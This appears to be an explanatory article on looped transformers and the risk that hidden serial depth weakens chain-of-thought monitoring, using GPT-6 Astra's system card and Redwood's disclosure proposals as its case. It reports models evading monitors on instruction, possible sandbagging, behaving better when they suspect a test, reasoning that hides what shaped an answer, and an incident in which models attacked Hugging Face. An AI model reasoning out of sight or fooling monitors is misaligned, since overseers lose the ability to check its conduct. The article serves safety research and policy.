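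For a fixed loop count, this is largely correct. A hidden chain of computation has the same maximum length in both models if each loop keeps its own key-value cache. The looped model has half as many weights in its layers, so it probably stores less knowledge. A commenter on *Why OpenAI's Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* argues that every larger model does more computation per token, and that Astra's reported increase in depth is moderate.

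But the argument compares the two models at the depth they currently use. The 64-layer model can't go deeper without new layers and new training, while the 32-layer model might also work at four or eight passes, for 128 or 256 layer applications. The post's author accepts this distinction in a reply to a reader, and sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than a conventional one if both have the same maximum depth. The author is still more concerned about looped models in general, because a developer can do all the training at a low loop count and hope that the model will work at a higher one, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The author therefore thinks someone is much more likely to build a very deep looped model than a conventional one of the same depth.

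How much a changeable depth matters for oversight depends on how the model was trained. Nanbeige4.2-3B was always trained with two passes through its layers, and models trained with a fixed number of passes tend to perform badly or unpredictably when run with more. For a safety test, it is therefore close to a conventional 44-layer model unless someone retrains it. Huginn was trained with anywhere from a few passes to more than 100, so comparing it to a conventional model of any single depth would be misleading.

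People also disagree about whether shared weights make a model easier or harder to oversee at a given depth. The post tentatively suggests that they make it slightly easier, because they restrict what the model can compute. A 64-layer model could imitate the looped one exactly if its last 32 layers were copies of its first 32, but the looped model can't imitate a 64-layer model whose layers all differ. A researcher studying the looped model's weights also has half as many layers to examine, although the same layer may do different work on each pass.

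The opposite view, based on what models learn in practice, is that shared weights could make oversight harder. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, a model with three layers looped four times could carry out much longer calculations without writing out the steps than a model with 12 distinct layers, although both had the same depth. The same could be true of planning if it resembles this repetitive, step-by-step work.

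The advantage wasn't consistent, though. Six layers looped twice did no better than the 12 distinct layers. The models were also tiny and worked on one artificial task. A plan to mislead an overseer would need knowledge of people and computer systems as well as repeated steps, and Zhu and colleagues found that looping adds no room to store knowledge. It is still unknown which effect is stronger in large models.

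## Whether the intermediate loops can be read

Extra loops would hide less from overseers if a monitor could read the hidden state after each one, and adjustable models look promising for this. When developers train at random loop counts, any loop may be the last, so the closing layers must be able to turn the state after each loop into a plausible next token. Ordinary training doesn't impose this requirement on the middle layers of a conventional model, or on the first pass of a model like GLM-5.4, which is always followed by a second.

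### Decoding one loop

Suppose Huginn is running 32 loops on "The capital of France is" and a monitor wants to read loop 6. The software copies the state s₆, sends the copy through the coda and gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

p₆ = C(s₆)

The model still passes the original s₆ to loop 7, so the reading doesn't affect the answer. Repeating this after every loop might show "Paris" rising from 5% to 60% to 95%. Each reading takes two extra layer applications, so reading all 31 intermediate loops would add 62 to the usual 132.

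Ouro has no separate closing layers. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes the equivalent procedure, which applies the final normalisation to the state and then projects it directly onto the vocabulary. Ouro's training scored the prediction after every pass, so the state should be readable after each one.

The intermediate loops are easier to read than the intermediate layers of a conventional model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) converted hidden states directly into tokens and counted how often the top token matched the one the model went on to write. In Ouro-2.6B, the two matched 64 to 71% of the time at the ends of loops, but only 1 to 7% of the time in the middle of a loop. Huginn's states matched 15 to 25% of the time even without the coda. In Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional model with 64 layers, the figure never exceeded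 9% between layers 8 and 40.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) calls Huginn's readings exact, because p₆ is what the model would output if it stopped at loop 6. This is true, but the earliest readings need some caution. Huginn almost never trained with four loops or fewer, so its coda was rarely trained to decode such early states. A reading at loop 2 accurately shows what the model would output then, but that prediction is poor, and the state may contain much more than the coda can extract.

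### What the readings show in Huginn

Cui and Ye ran Huginn for 30 loops on each of 260 four-choice questions and decoded the probabilities of the four options after every loop. They repeated each question with 25 random orderings of the options. On a question about how starfish are classified, the probabilities began roughly even, then "fish" took the lead, and "echinoderm" overtook it in later loops.

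Cui and Ye count a run as backtracking when one option leads for at least three loops in a row and another later does the same and is ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of runs. In 72% of these switches, the option that lost its lead was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third is a fairer baseline. The 72% figure is well above both.

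Predictions also took longer to settle on harder questions, needing 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract describes this as 54% fewer loops for the easy questions, but the reduction is about 35%.) When Cui and Ye removed the correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 loops.

Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn can detect and correct its own errors. Their readings support the weaker claim that the leading answer often changes and that the changes follow a pattern. Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Runs with a switch were 34% more accurate than runs without one, but the two groups contain different questions, so the switching may not be the cause.

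In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps behind Huginn's answers. They gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran 16 loops. It got 19% right. From the correct answers, they picked 67 in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If Huginn worked through this problem in order, 6 should become likely before 7.

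Lu and colleagues found instead that both digits climbed the rankings quickly in the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop. This could mean that the model was re-evaluating the result, but they leave that open.

They also found that the readings depend heavily on where in the loop they are taken. After the last of the four core layers, the coda gave sensible candidates such as "6", "5" and "1", while converting the same state directly into tokens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships". After the first core layer, the direct conversion gave digits, while the coda gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Training makes the state readable at the point where the loop might stop, through the layers that would then process it, but doesn't ensure that the state is readable at the layers in between.

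The failure to find intermediate steps in Huginn's loops is weak evidence about stronger models, because Huginn may have carried out few such steps. Without written reasoning, it solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems at four loops and 4.9% at 32, and it did no better at 256. With written reasoning, it solved 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the scoring treats answer format.

### Circles and drifts

Geiping and colleagues plotted the path of each token's hidden state. Each state has 5,280 numbers, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They drew the paths along the top six directions in three two-dimensional plots.

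Many paths settled at a point, but others circled or drifted. In a GSM8K problem that begins with Claire making a 3-egg omelette, the state for "3" circled in all three plots. In a different prompt, the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a drift could let the model count its loops, and they compare the circles to periodic patterns that other researchers have found in conventional transformers trained on arithmetic.

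The plots show that the loop treats tokens differently depending on context. States took longest to settle on the key words of a question, although the training objective didn't require this. But the plots don't show that the model uses the circles to do arithmetic. The "3" is a number given in the problem, not a result, and similar circles appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks". Geiping and colleagues also hand-picked the few examples and didn't test whether disturbing a circle changed the answer.

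The later parts of these paths may not matter much for most tokens. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that halving Huginn's depth raises its prediction loss by only 0.0018. That is an average, so a few hard tokens could still depend on the later loops.

### How often the reading changes

If the readings are the same after every loop, a monitor gains nothing from reading more than one. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they differ in eight models, by finding the loop after which the top prediction for each token of an answer no longer changed. The models included Parcae, four versions of Ouro, and Rec-OLMo, which is a converted model of the kind McLeish and colleagues make.

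Several others have measured agreement between Ouro's loops. Zhu and colleagues asked the model whether pairs of questions from the website Quora mean the same thing and compared its answers after different passes. Someone who had been experimenting with Ouro-2.6B also reported on agreement in a forum comment, but gave no details of the text used.

| Source | Model and text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
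| Olszowiec and colleagues | Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, own answers | Final choice already made at loop 1 | 76–89% |
| Olszowiec and colleagues | Huginn, own answers | Final choice already made at loop 1 | 33% |
| Wang and Reid | Ouro-2.6B, Wikipedia text | Loop 3 agrees with loop 4 | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ouro-1.4B, question pairs | Loop 2 agrees with loop 4 | 36% |
| Forum comment | Ouro-2.6B, text not stated | Same token after every loop | Over 95% |

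The type of text probably explains much of the spread. A model's own answer consists of tokens it assigned high probability, and many of them are routine grammar. Wikipedia text is less predictable, and Ouro's first loop agreed with its last on only about 60% of tokens there. The comment's figure is higher than either controlled study would suggest, so it's best treated as a rough impression.

The 36% agreement between Ouro's second and fourth passes is oddly low, because there are only two possible answers and coin tosses would agree half the time. The two passes probably lean towards different default answers. The disagreement shows that the second pass doesn't settle the final answer. Zhu and colleagues also take it as a sign that later passes keep working on the question and don't just justify an answer the model had already reached, but a change in the default would produce the same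 disagreement without the model carefully reconsidering each pair.

The forum commenter suggests showing a monitor only the tokens whose reading changed between loops, since those are where the extra depth made a difference. The commenter adds that many of the changes were in phrasing, not ideas, and that seeing a change doesn't tell you why it happened. A monitor like this would have much more to look at with Huginn, because it took 8 to 11 of 16 loops for 90% of Huginn's predictions to become final.

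### A readable guess isn't a readable argument

Suppose a model has to find the remainder when (4 × 7) + 10 is divided by 23. One part of its hidden state holds the working, and the other holds the current guess. The loop uses both parts, but the closing layers use only the guess.

| After loop | Working | Guess, which the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3 |
| 2 | 38 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |

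The monitor reads 3, 12 and 15. Each is a plausible answer, which is all that training at random loop counts requires, but none shows the method the model used. Real states don't divide this neatly, but they have plenty of room for intermediate work that the closing layers don't use. A log of Huginn's top eight tokens after a loop takes 256 bits, with 16 for each token and 16 for its probability, while the state itself takes more than 84,000.

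A monitor could also let the model write several tokens at a low loop count and read those. Zhu and colleagues propose something like this for Ouro, with a safety check on a draft from an early pass before the user sees the final text, but they report no test of it. The draft is also what a shallower model would write, not an account of what the deeper one computed.

Wang and Reid got closer to the working with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They measured how small changes to a state at one layer affect the state at a later layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

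J = average of ∂(later state) / ∂(earlier state)

Multiplying a hidden state by J estimates what it contributes to the later state, and the lens then converts that estimate into words. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens gave words such as "boots" and "shoe" in Ouro's first loop. In the second loop it gave "Italy", the unstated step between the prompt and the answer. So some intermediate reasoning in a looped model is readable, at least for simple facts.

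Repeated weights also reduce the work needed to use the tool. In Huginn, lenses that Wang and Reid fitted separately for different loops were almost identical, so a single lens would work for all of them. Olszowiec and colleagues similarly found that the parts of the attention step they examined kept the same roles from loop to loop. A researcher who works out what one of these parts does in the first loop probably doesn't have to start again in the second.

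But a concept can be readable at one loop without the later loops depending on it. When Wang and Reid erased a single relevant concept from Ouro's state during the second loop, all 42 answers they tracked stayed correct, because later loops rebuilt it. When they erased ten directions instead of one, only six stayed correct. Huginn recomputes even more. Wang and Reid replaced the prompt information that its core receives on every loop with that of a slightly different prompt, in some runs as late as loop 12 of 16. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, regardless of what the earlier loops had computed.

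The lens detects only content that is influencing the next token, so it also can't distinguish a concept that is absent from one that the model is holding for later. This matters for oversight because the lens could easily miss a plan that the model will act on 200 tokens from now.

Readings of intermediate states can become less useful for oversight if developers train on them. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes LSRL, a method that decodes each of Huginn's intermediate states, has another language model grade the result and rewards good grades. LSRL raised scores on GSM8K by 4.27%. If a developer rewarded readings for looking safe, the model might learn to produce safe-looking readings while the rest of the state computes something the readings don't show.

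### Probes and autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to answer one question from a hidden state, such as whether a request is harmful. Several groups have tried probes on looped models. As described earlier, a probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones after a single Ouro loop. In the Quora test, probes on the states within a pass predicted that pass's answer well, but probes on the state handed over from the previous pass didn't. The new pass was evidently computing something that a simple probe couldn't find in the state it received.

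*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict, before a version of Ouro gave an answer, whether that answer would be right. Probes trained on the second or third loop worked on the fourth without measurable loss, but those trained on the first loop did worse there, by 0.11 to 0.21. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe works at every depth, and would want to check it at any loop count the operator might use.

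Probes take little enough compute to run on every token, but each one detects only what its developer chose to look for. Written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, are meant to be more open-ended. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another reconstructs the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic developed them on conventional models, and none of the looped-model studies described here used them. They could probably be adapted, since a looped model's hidden states are also vectors, but someone would have to check that the descriptions remain accurate across loops.

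Redwood Research's depth measure doesn't accept text from these autoencoders as a substitute for written reasoning if training has strongly optimised that text to encode hidden states. The worry is that the words could become a code for the vectors and stop meaning what a reader takes them to mean. Redwood doesn't present this counting rule as a test of how well the autoencoders work.

Another, more basic reason for doubt is that the model never uses the description. If the description leaves out an important step, the next loop still has the full state and continues. A model that needs its chain of thought to finish a task can't leave a necessary step out of it in the same way.

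### DiffusionGemma and the bottleneck test

A direct test of whether a model relies on unreadable information is to remove that information and see whether the model still works. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports such a test. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, not a looped transformer like those described so far, but it has a similar problem. It fills a block of positions with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, along with a vector for each position that people can't read directly.

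If those vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times.

Each one is a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary:

S = Σ p(w) × v(w)

Here p(w) is the predicted probability of token w and v(w) is that token's vector. A position that is 70% "Paris" and 30% "Lyon" passes on 0.7 times the vector for "Paris" plus 0.3 times the vector for "Lyon". Thousands of tiny probabilities could in principle carry a hidden message, so Engels and colleagues replaced every probability below 3% with a constant. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. They then examined the remaining tokens in 800 conversations. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens were the final token for that position, a token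 from a nearby position, or close in meaning to one of those.

This is stronger evidence than a readable guess because it shows the model can work with little more than the readable part. But the final text still isn't a complete record. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it first filled in the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 was necessary to the calculation but never appeared in the answer, so a monitor would have needed the intermediate versions to see it.

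DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on a set of monitorability tests. This may be partly because it writes its longer answers in many blocks, one after another, each building on the finished text of the one before.

Researchers could run the same test on a looped model by replacing the state between two loops with a mixture of a few token vectors and measuring how far the scores fall. None of the looped-model studies described here did this. Ouro seems a better candidate than Huginn, because its training already pushes the state at the end of each loop towards a token prediction. Huginn passes its raw state into the next loop, and nothing in its design keeps that state close to the token vectors. Engels and colleagues say their result depends on DiffusionGemma having a step that does this, and that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only the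 outcome, could make a model's hidden states much harder to read.

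## GPT-6 Astra and the disclosure proposals that followed

Google DeepMind's researchers could test DiffusionGemma's hidden vectors because they knew exactly what the model passes from one revision to the next, and they published those details. Outsiders know much less about GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model at the centre of a public dispute about looping in September 2026. They have a news report that cites an unnamed source, some short posts by OpenAI staff, and the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

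### The report, the alarm and the reply

About two days before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints long passages of the article. Efrati wrote that the technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. He added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry worried more about developers who might take the technique further. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that the article likened the design to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

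Many safety researchers reacted before they knew how much looping was involved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Tech Brew reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that it was "potentially reckless".

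The July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face added to the concern. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. If the models had done that reasoning in hidden states, the investigators would have had much less evidence.

It is less clear that OpenAI had broken an agreement. Efrati pointed to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which cites the work on Huginn. But a paper with individual co-authors from several companies doesn't commit their employers to anything.

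OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

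The reply calmed some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true", but he called the clarification great news because it implied only a minor increase in hidden depth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the same group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but pointed out that other companies might go further. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. He said this would take careful technical specifications as well as political will.

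Some press coverage overstated how drastic looping is. Astra still writes a chain of thought, but Kahn wrote that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language. That would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in hidden states.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki's sentence doesn't establish whether Astra uses looping because, as Raschka points out, it could also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Raschka thinks Astra very probably does use looping, but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it.

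Other OpenAI staff made statements that seem to conflict. Kahn reports that several researchers said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that the model does some looping. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's lead author, who had by then joined OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a recurrent model at the largest scale would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that "this day is not today". His colleague Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using "neuralese" models, a nickname for models that reason in vectors instead of words. These statements could all be true if Astra repeats some layers a few times, and Korbak and Carroll meant models that do most of their reasoning in hidden states.

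| Claim about Astra | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | OpenAI's statement |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI | OpenAI's finding |
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information | Reported, from an unnamed source |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information and Kahn | Reported |
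| It runs three or four loops | *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* | Guess |
| It has about 180 layers of depth, against 120 for GPT-4 | Astral Codex Ten | Invented for illustration |
| Its operator can change the loop count | Greenblatt raised the possibility | Unknown |

The guess of three or four loops starts from Pachocki's limit. The post assumes that a looped model would have somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, so this calculation uses Astral Codex Ten's figure of 120. Doubling that gives 240 layer applications, which a 60-layer model would reach in four passes through its whole stack and an 80-layer model in three.

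But if only 10 of the 60 layers looped and the other 50 ran once, the model could run 19 loops within the limit, since 50 + (10 × 19) = 240. Pachocki's statement therefore reveals little about the number of loops, but it does limit the depth, which matters more for oversight.

The statement limits Astra's depth only at current settings, though. Greenblatt replied that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Pachocki hasn't said whether Astra was trained at one loop count or at many, so outsiders can't tell whether it is more like Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has a fixed two passes, or Huginn, which is adjustable.

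According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later. The safety report's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists clarifications to the alignment tests, corrected health scores and new appendices on other products, but no description of Astra's architecture.

### What the system card found

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, mostly compares Astra with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability.

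To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform a task and then had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done. For example, the testers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. In some tests the monitor saw only the chain of thought, in others only the actions and final output, and in others everything. OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean, which comes to

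score = (share of true cases it detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything detects every true case but clears nothing, so it scores zero.

At most reasoning lengths, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra. OpenAI plots these results against reasoning length and gives no single figure for the decline.

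Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. In two sets of tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when its reasoning was as long. One set adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning contained a justification that appeared independent of the opinion.

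The next table lists the card's main figures, including those from UK AISI's tests. Its last four rows concern alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in UK AISI's tests | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
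| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tries to get around a barrier after a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first two rows show what OpenAI calls controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. For example, a tester might tell the model to reason only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words. OpenAI treats a high score as a warning sign because a model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, mostly against monitors that read only its reasoning. OpenAI also says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming.

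OpenAI nevertheless concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and says this made it confident enough to release Astra. Mowshowitz objects that some of the evidence for this conclusion depends on reading the chain of thought. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. If it detected Astra's serious violations at half the rate it detected Sol's, Astra's 34 flags would be equivalent to 68 for Sol, and the true numbers would be roughly equal.

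A gap that large seems unlikely for serious violations, which include visible acts such as deleting data without approval. The tests with warnings and workplaces also measure the model's actions, so shorter reasoning doesn't directly affect them. They still support OpenAI's conclusion, though they cover only the situations the testers built.

Another problem is that Astra may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These figures include only what the models wrote down, so the true rates could be higher. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of its own samples at one of the higher effort settings. It said low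 rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness and only three days of testing.

### Whether looping caused the decline

The card compares two finished models, Astra and Sol, that differ in many ways. Astra is more capable, was trained differently and may have a different architecture. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a similar model without loops, and the card doesn't include that comparison.

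OpenAI says in the card that it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the increase in controllability, which is only one part of the decline in monitorability. In a post, Korbak attributed the whole decline to a jump in intelligence, ruling out both architecture changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

The published evidence for this is a pattern in how controllability has changed. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Controllability also rose across a few generations of models, together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. But looping could itself increase that ability, so the second finding doesn't rule out looping. OpenAI's staff may have better evidence that they haven't published.

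Pachocki gave a fuller account in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay from 6 September that Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes them harder to separate from the private reasoning that OpenAI has tried to leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

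Raschka's simpler explanation is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. This explanation fits OpenAI's finding that most of the decline came from shorter reasoning.

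Looping can also shorten written reasoning, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.4, so this finding is consistent with both explanations. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research warns that some architectural changes could significantly reduce monitorability. If Astra is deeper than Sol, that extra depth may have contributed, but Redwood's warning is general and not a finding about Astra.

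Mowshowitz argues that capability alone doesn't explain a decline this large. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve five-to-nine-minute mathematics problems without written reasoning, not 30-minute ones. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter" and suspects that looping accounts for some of it. His other possible explanations are unintended training pressure on the chain of thought and training data that describes how AI companies monitor their models. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the 30-minute figure.

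These figures are not enough to determine how much of Astra's longer time horizon comes from its depth. Its horizon on mathematics is 8.6 times Sol's. According to the relation described earlier, in which 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, Astra would need roughly 2.3 times as many layers as Sol to account for the whole increase. Depth could therefore explain most of the increase if Astra were twice as deep as Sol, but very little if Sol were almost as deep as Astra. OpenAI hasn't published Sol's depth, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 instead. Repeated layers also probably lengthen the horizon less than distinct ones do.

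If Astra's loop count is adjustable, OpenAI could learn more by repeating the monitorability tests on the same weights at several loop counts. Fewer loops would also make the model less capable, so the testers would need to compare each setting with an unlooped model of similar ability. If the count is fixed, OpenAI could train and compare two smaller models, one with loops and one without, but outsiders can't run either experiment.

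### Redwood's depth reports

On 10 September, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies report the depth of their models, share evidence about monitorability, and publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning.

Redwood wants the depth reports to cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. A company can abandon a design more easily at that stage than after building products on it. Redwood suggests giving each model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated by the same method. Pachocki also gave a multiple, but of GPT-4, a closed model whose depth outsiders don't know.

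The employees reviewers interview would also have a way to report false claims to them. Interviews would work well for a model with a fixed depth, because an answer about depth stays true until the company builds another model. If the depth is adjustable, a truthful answer could be out of date a day later, so reviewers would also need records of the loop counts in use or a commitment from the company to report any increase.

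Redwood also suggests that a company test how much a change improves a model's performance without written reasoning, and compare this with the improvement in its overall performance. Suppose past models gained two points overall for every point they gained without written reasoning. If extra loops then added six points without written reasoning but only two overall, the loops would mostly be increasing the model's ability to reason out of sight. This measure could reveal more about an adjustable model, because the company could make the comparison at each loop count using the same weights.

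Besides depth, Redwood asks companies to describe how their AI agents communicate with each other. Agents that work together could exchange hidden states, or parts of their key-value caches, instead of text. This could allow a lot of unreadable communication while adding little depth.

### Shared tests and published policies

Redwood's second proposal is that companies publish what they know about how well their models can be monitored, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own tests. In one kind of test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to evade monitors. The fine-tuning would make it harder for the model to hide its ability by deliberately failing.

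Redwood's suggested steps do not include raising the loop count. For a model with adjustable depth, the most informative test would combine fine-tuning with the highest loop count at which the model still works well.

Reviewers would also study misbehaviour in real use, looking for the largest reasoning steps the model took without writing them down. They would need to know how many loops the model ran on the tokens in question to tell whether it could take such a step at its usual depth or only at an unusually deep setting.

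Redwood suggests reviews about every six months, and possibly also when a new architecture or training method produces a much deeper model. But a company can raise an existing model's loop count without a new architecture or training method, so it could pass a review, raise the count the next day and run the deeper model for almost six months before the next review. A better trigger would be any large increase in the depth at which a model runs, whatever the cause.

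Under Redwood's third proposal, each company would publish its policy on architectures that could hide more reasoning, including how it identifies them, what evidence would convince it that one is safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly what share of research computing and staff goes into such designs.

Such a policy could set a maximum loop count for every use of a model, including internal research. But Redwood leaves the policy's content to the companies. A company could comply by publishing a policy that permits any number of loops, and the public would at least know that the company had set no limit.

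### Promises and common limits

The companies' own commitments are looser. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief says only that companies might turn down a small gain that greatly reduces legibility. With an adjustable model, going from two loops to three might reduce legibility only slightly, as might going from three to four. A company that considered each step separately could reach 16 loops without ever facing the large loss the brief describes.

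OpenAI promises in the system card that it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. One advantage over a limit on depth is that this promise covers a loss from any cause, including loops, training or greater capability. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card where the limit lies or who would check it, though it planned to share more in the following months. For an adjustable model, the promise would mean little unless OpenAI measured monitorability at the highest loop count it intended to use.

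OpenAI staff have also called for limits that apply to all developers. Carroll wrote that it should be in every company's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability, because nobody wants very capable models that can do serious harm undetected. In his September essay, Pachocki calls for governments to turn voluntary safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's own, into widely mandated "safety bars" that developers must meet to continue. He suggests independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

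A common limit on depth would need a common unit. The loop count is unsuitable because a loop can contain four layers, as in Huginn, or 28, as in GLM-5.4. Even opaque serial depth has more than one version. The rule would also have to specify whether it applies to the depth in normal use or to the greatest depth the model can usefully reach. The second is stricter, but a regulator would have to test the model to enforce it.

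Dean Ball, a policy writer who has joined OpenAI, saw the panic over Astra as an argument for mandatory audits. He compared it to people arguing online about a public company's finances when they should have been able to read audited accounts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who supports such audits, replied that until they are done regularly and with deep enough access, people will keep arguing from the little information they have. Repeating the audits is essential for models with adjustable depth, because the depth can change while the weights stay the same.

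The positions of other leading companies are less clear. According to the Turkish news site Mynet, which relays a TechCrunch summary of The Information's article, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth. This account is third-hand, and discussing a technique is far from adopting it. Google DeepMind's researchers devised the original depth measure and published figures for DiffusionGemma, so a large company can disclose this kind of information about at least some of its models.

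Companies that release their models' weights disclose the architecture anyway. Anyone who downloads Nanbeige4.2-3B can count its layers and passes, and the same will be true of GLM-5.4 if Z.ai releases it as planned. But these companies can't control or report the loop counts other people choose, so a depth report for an open adjustable model would have to give the greatest depth at which the model works well.
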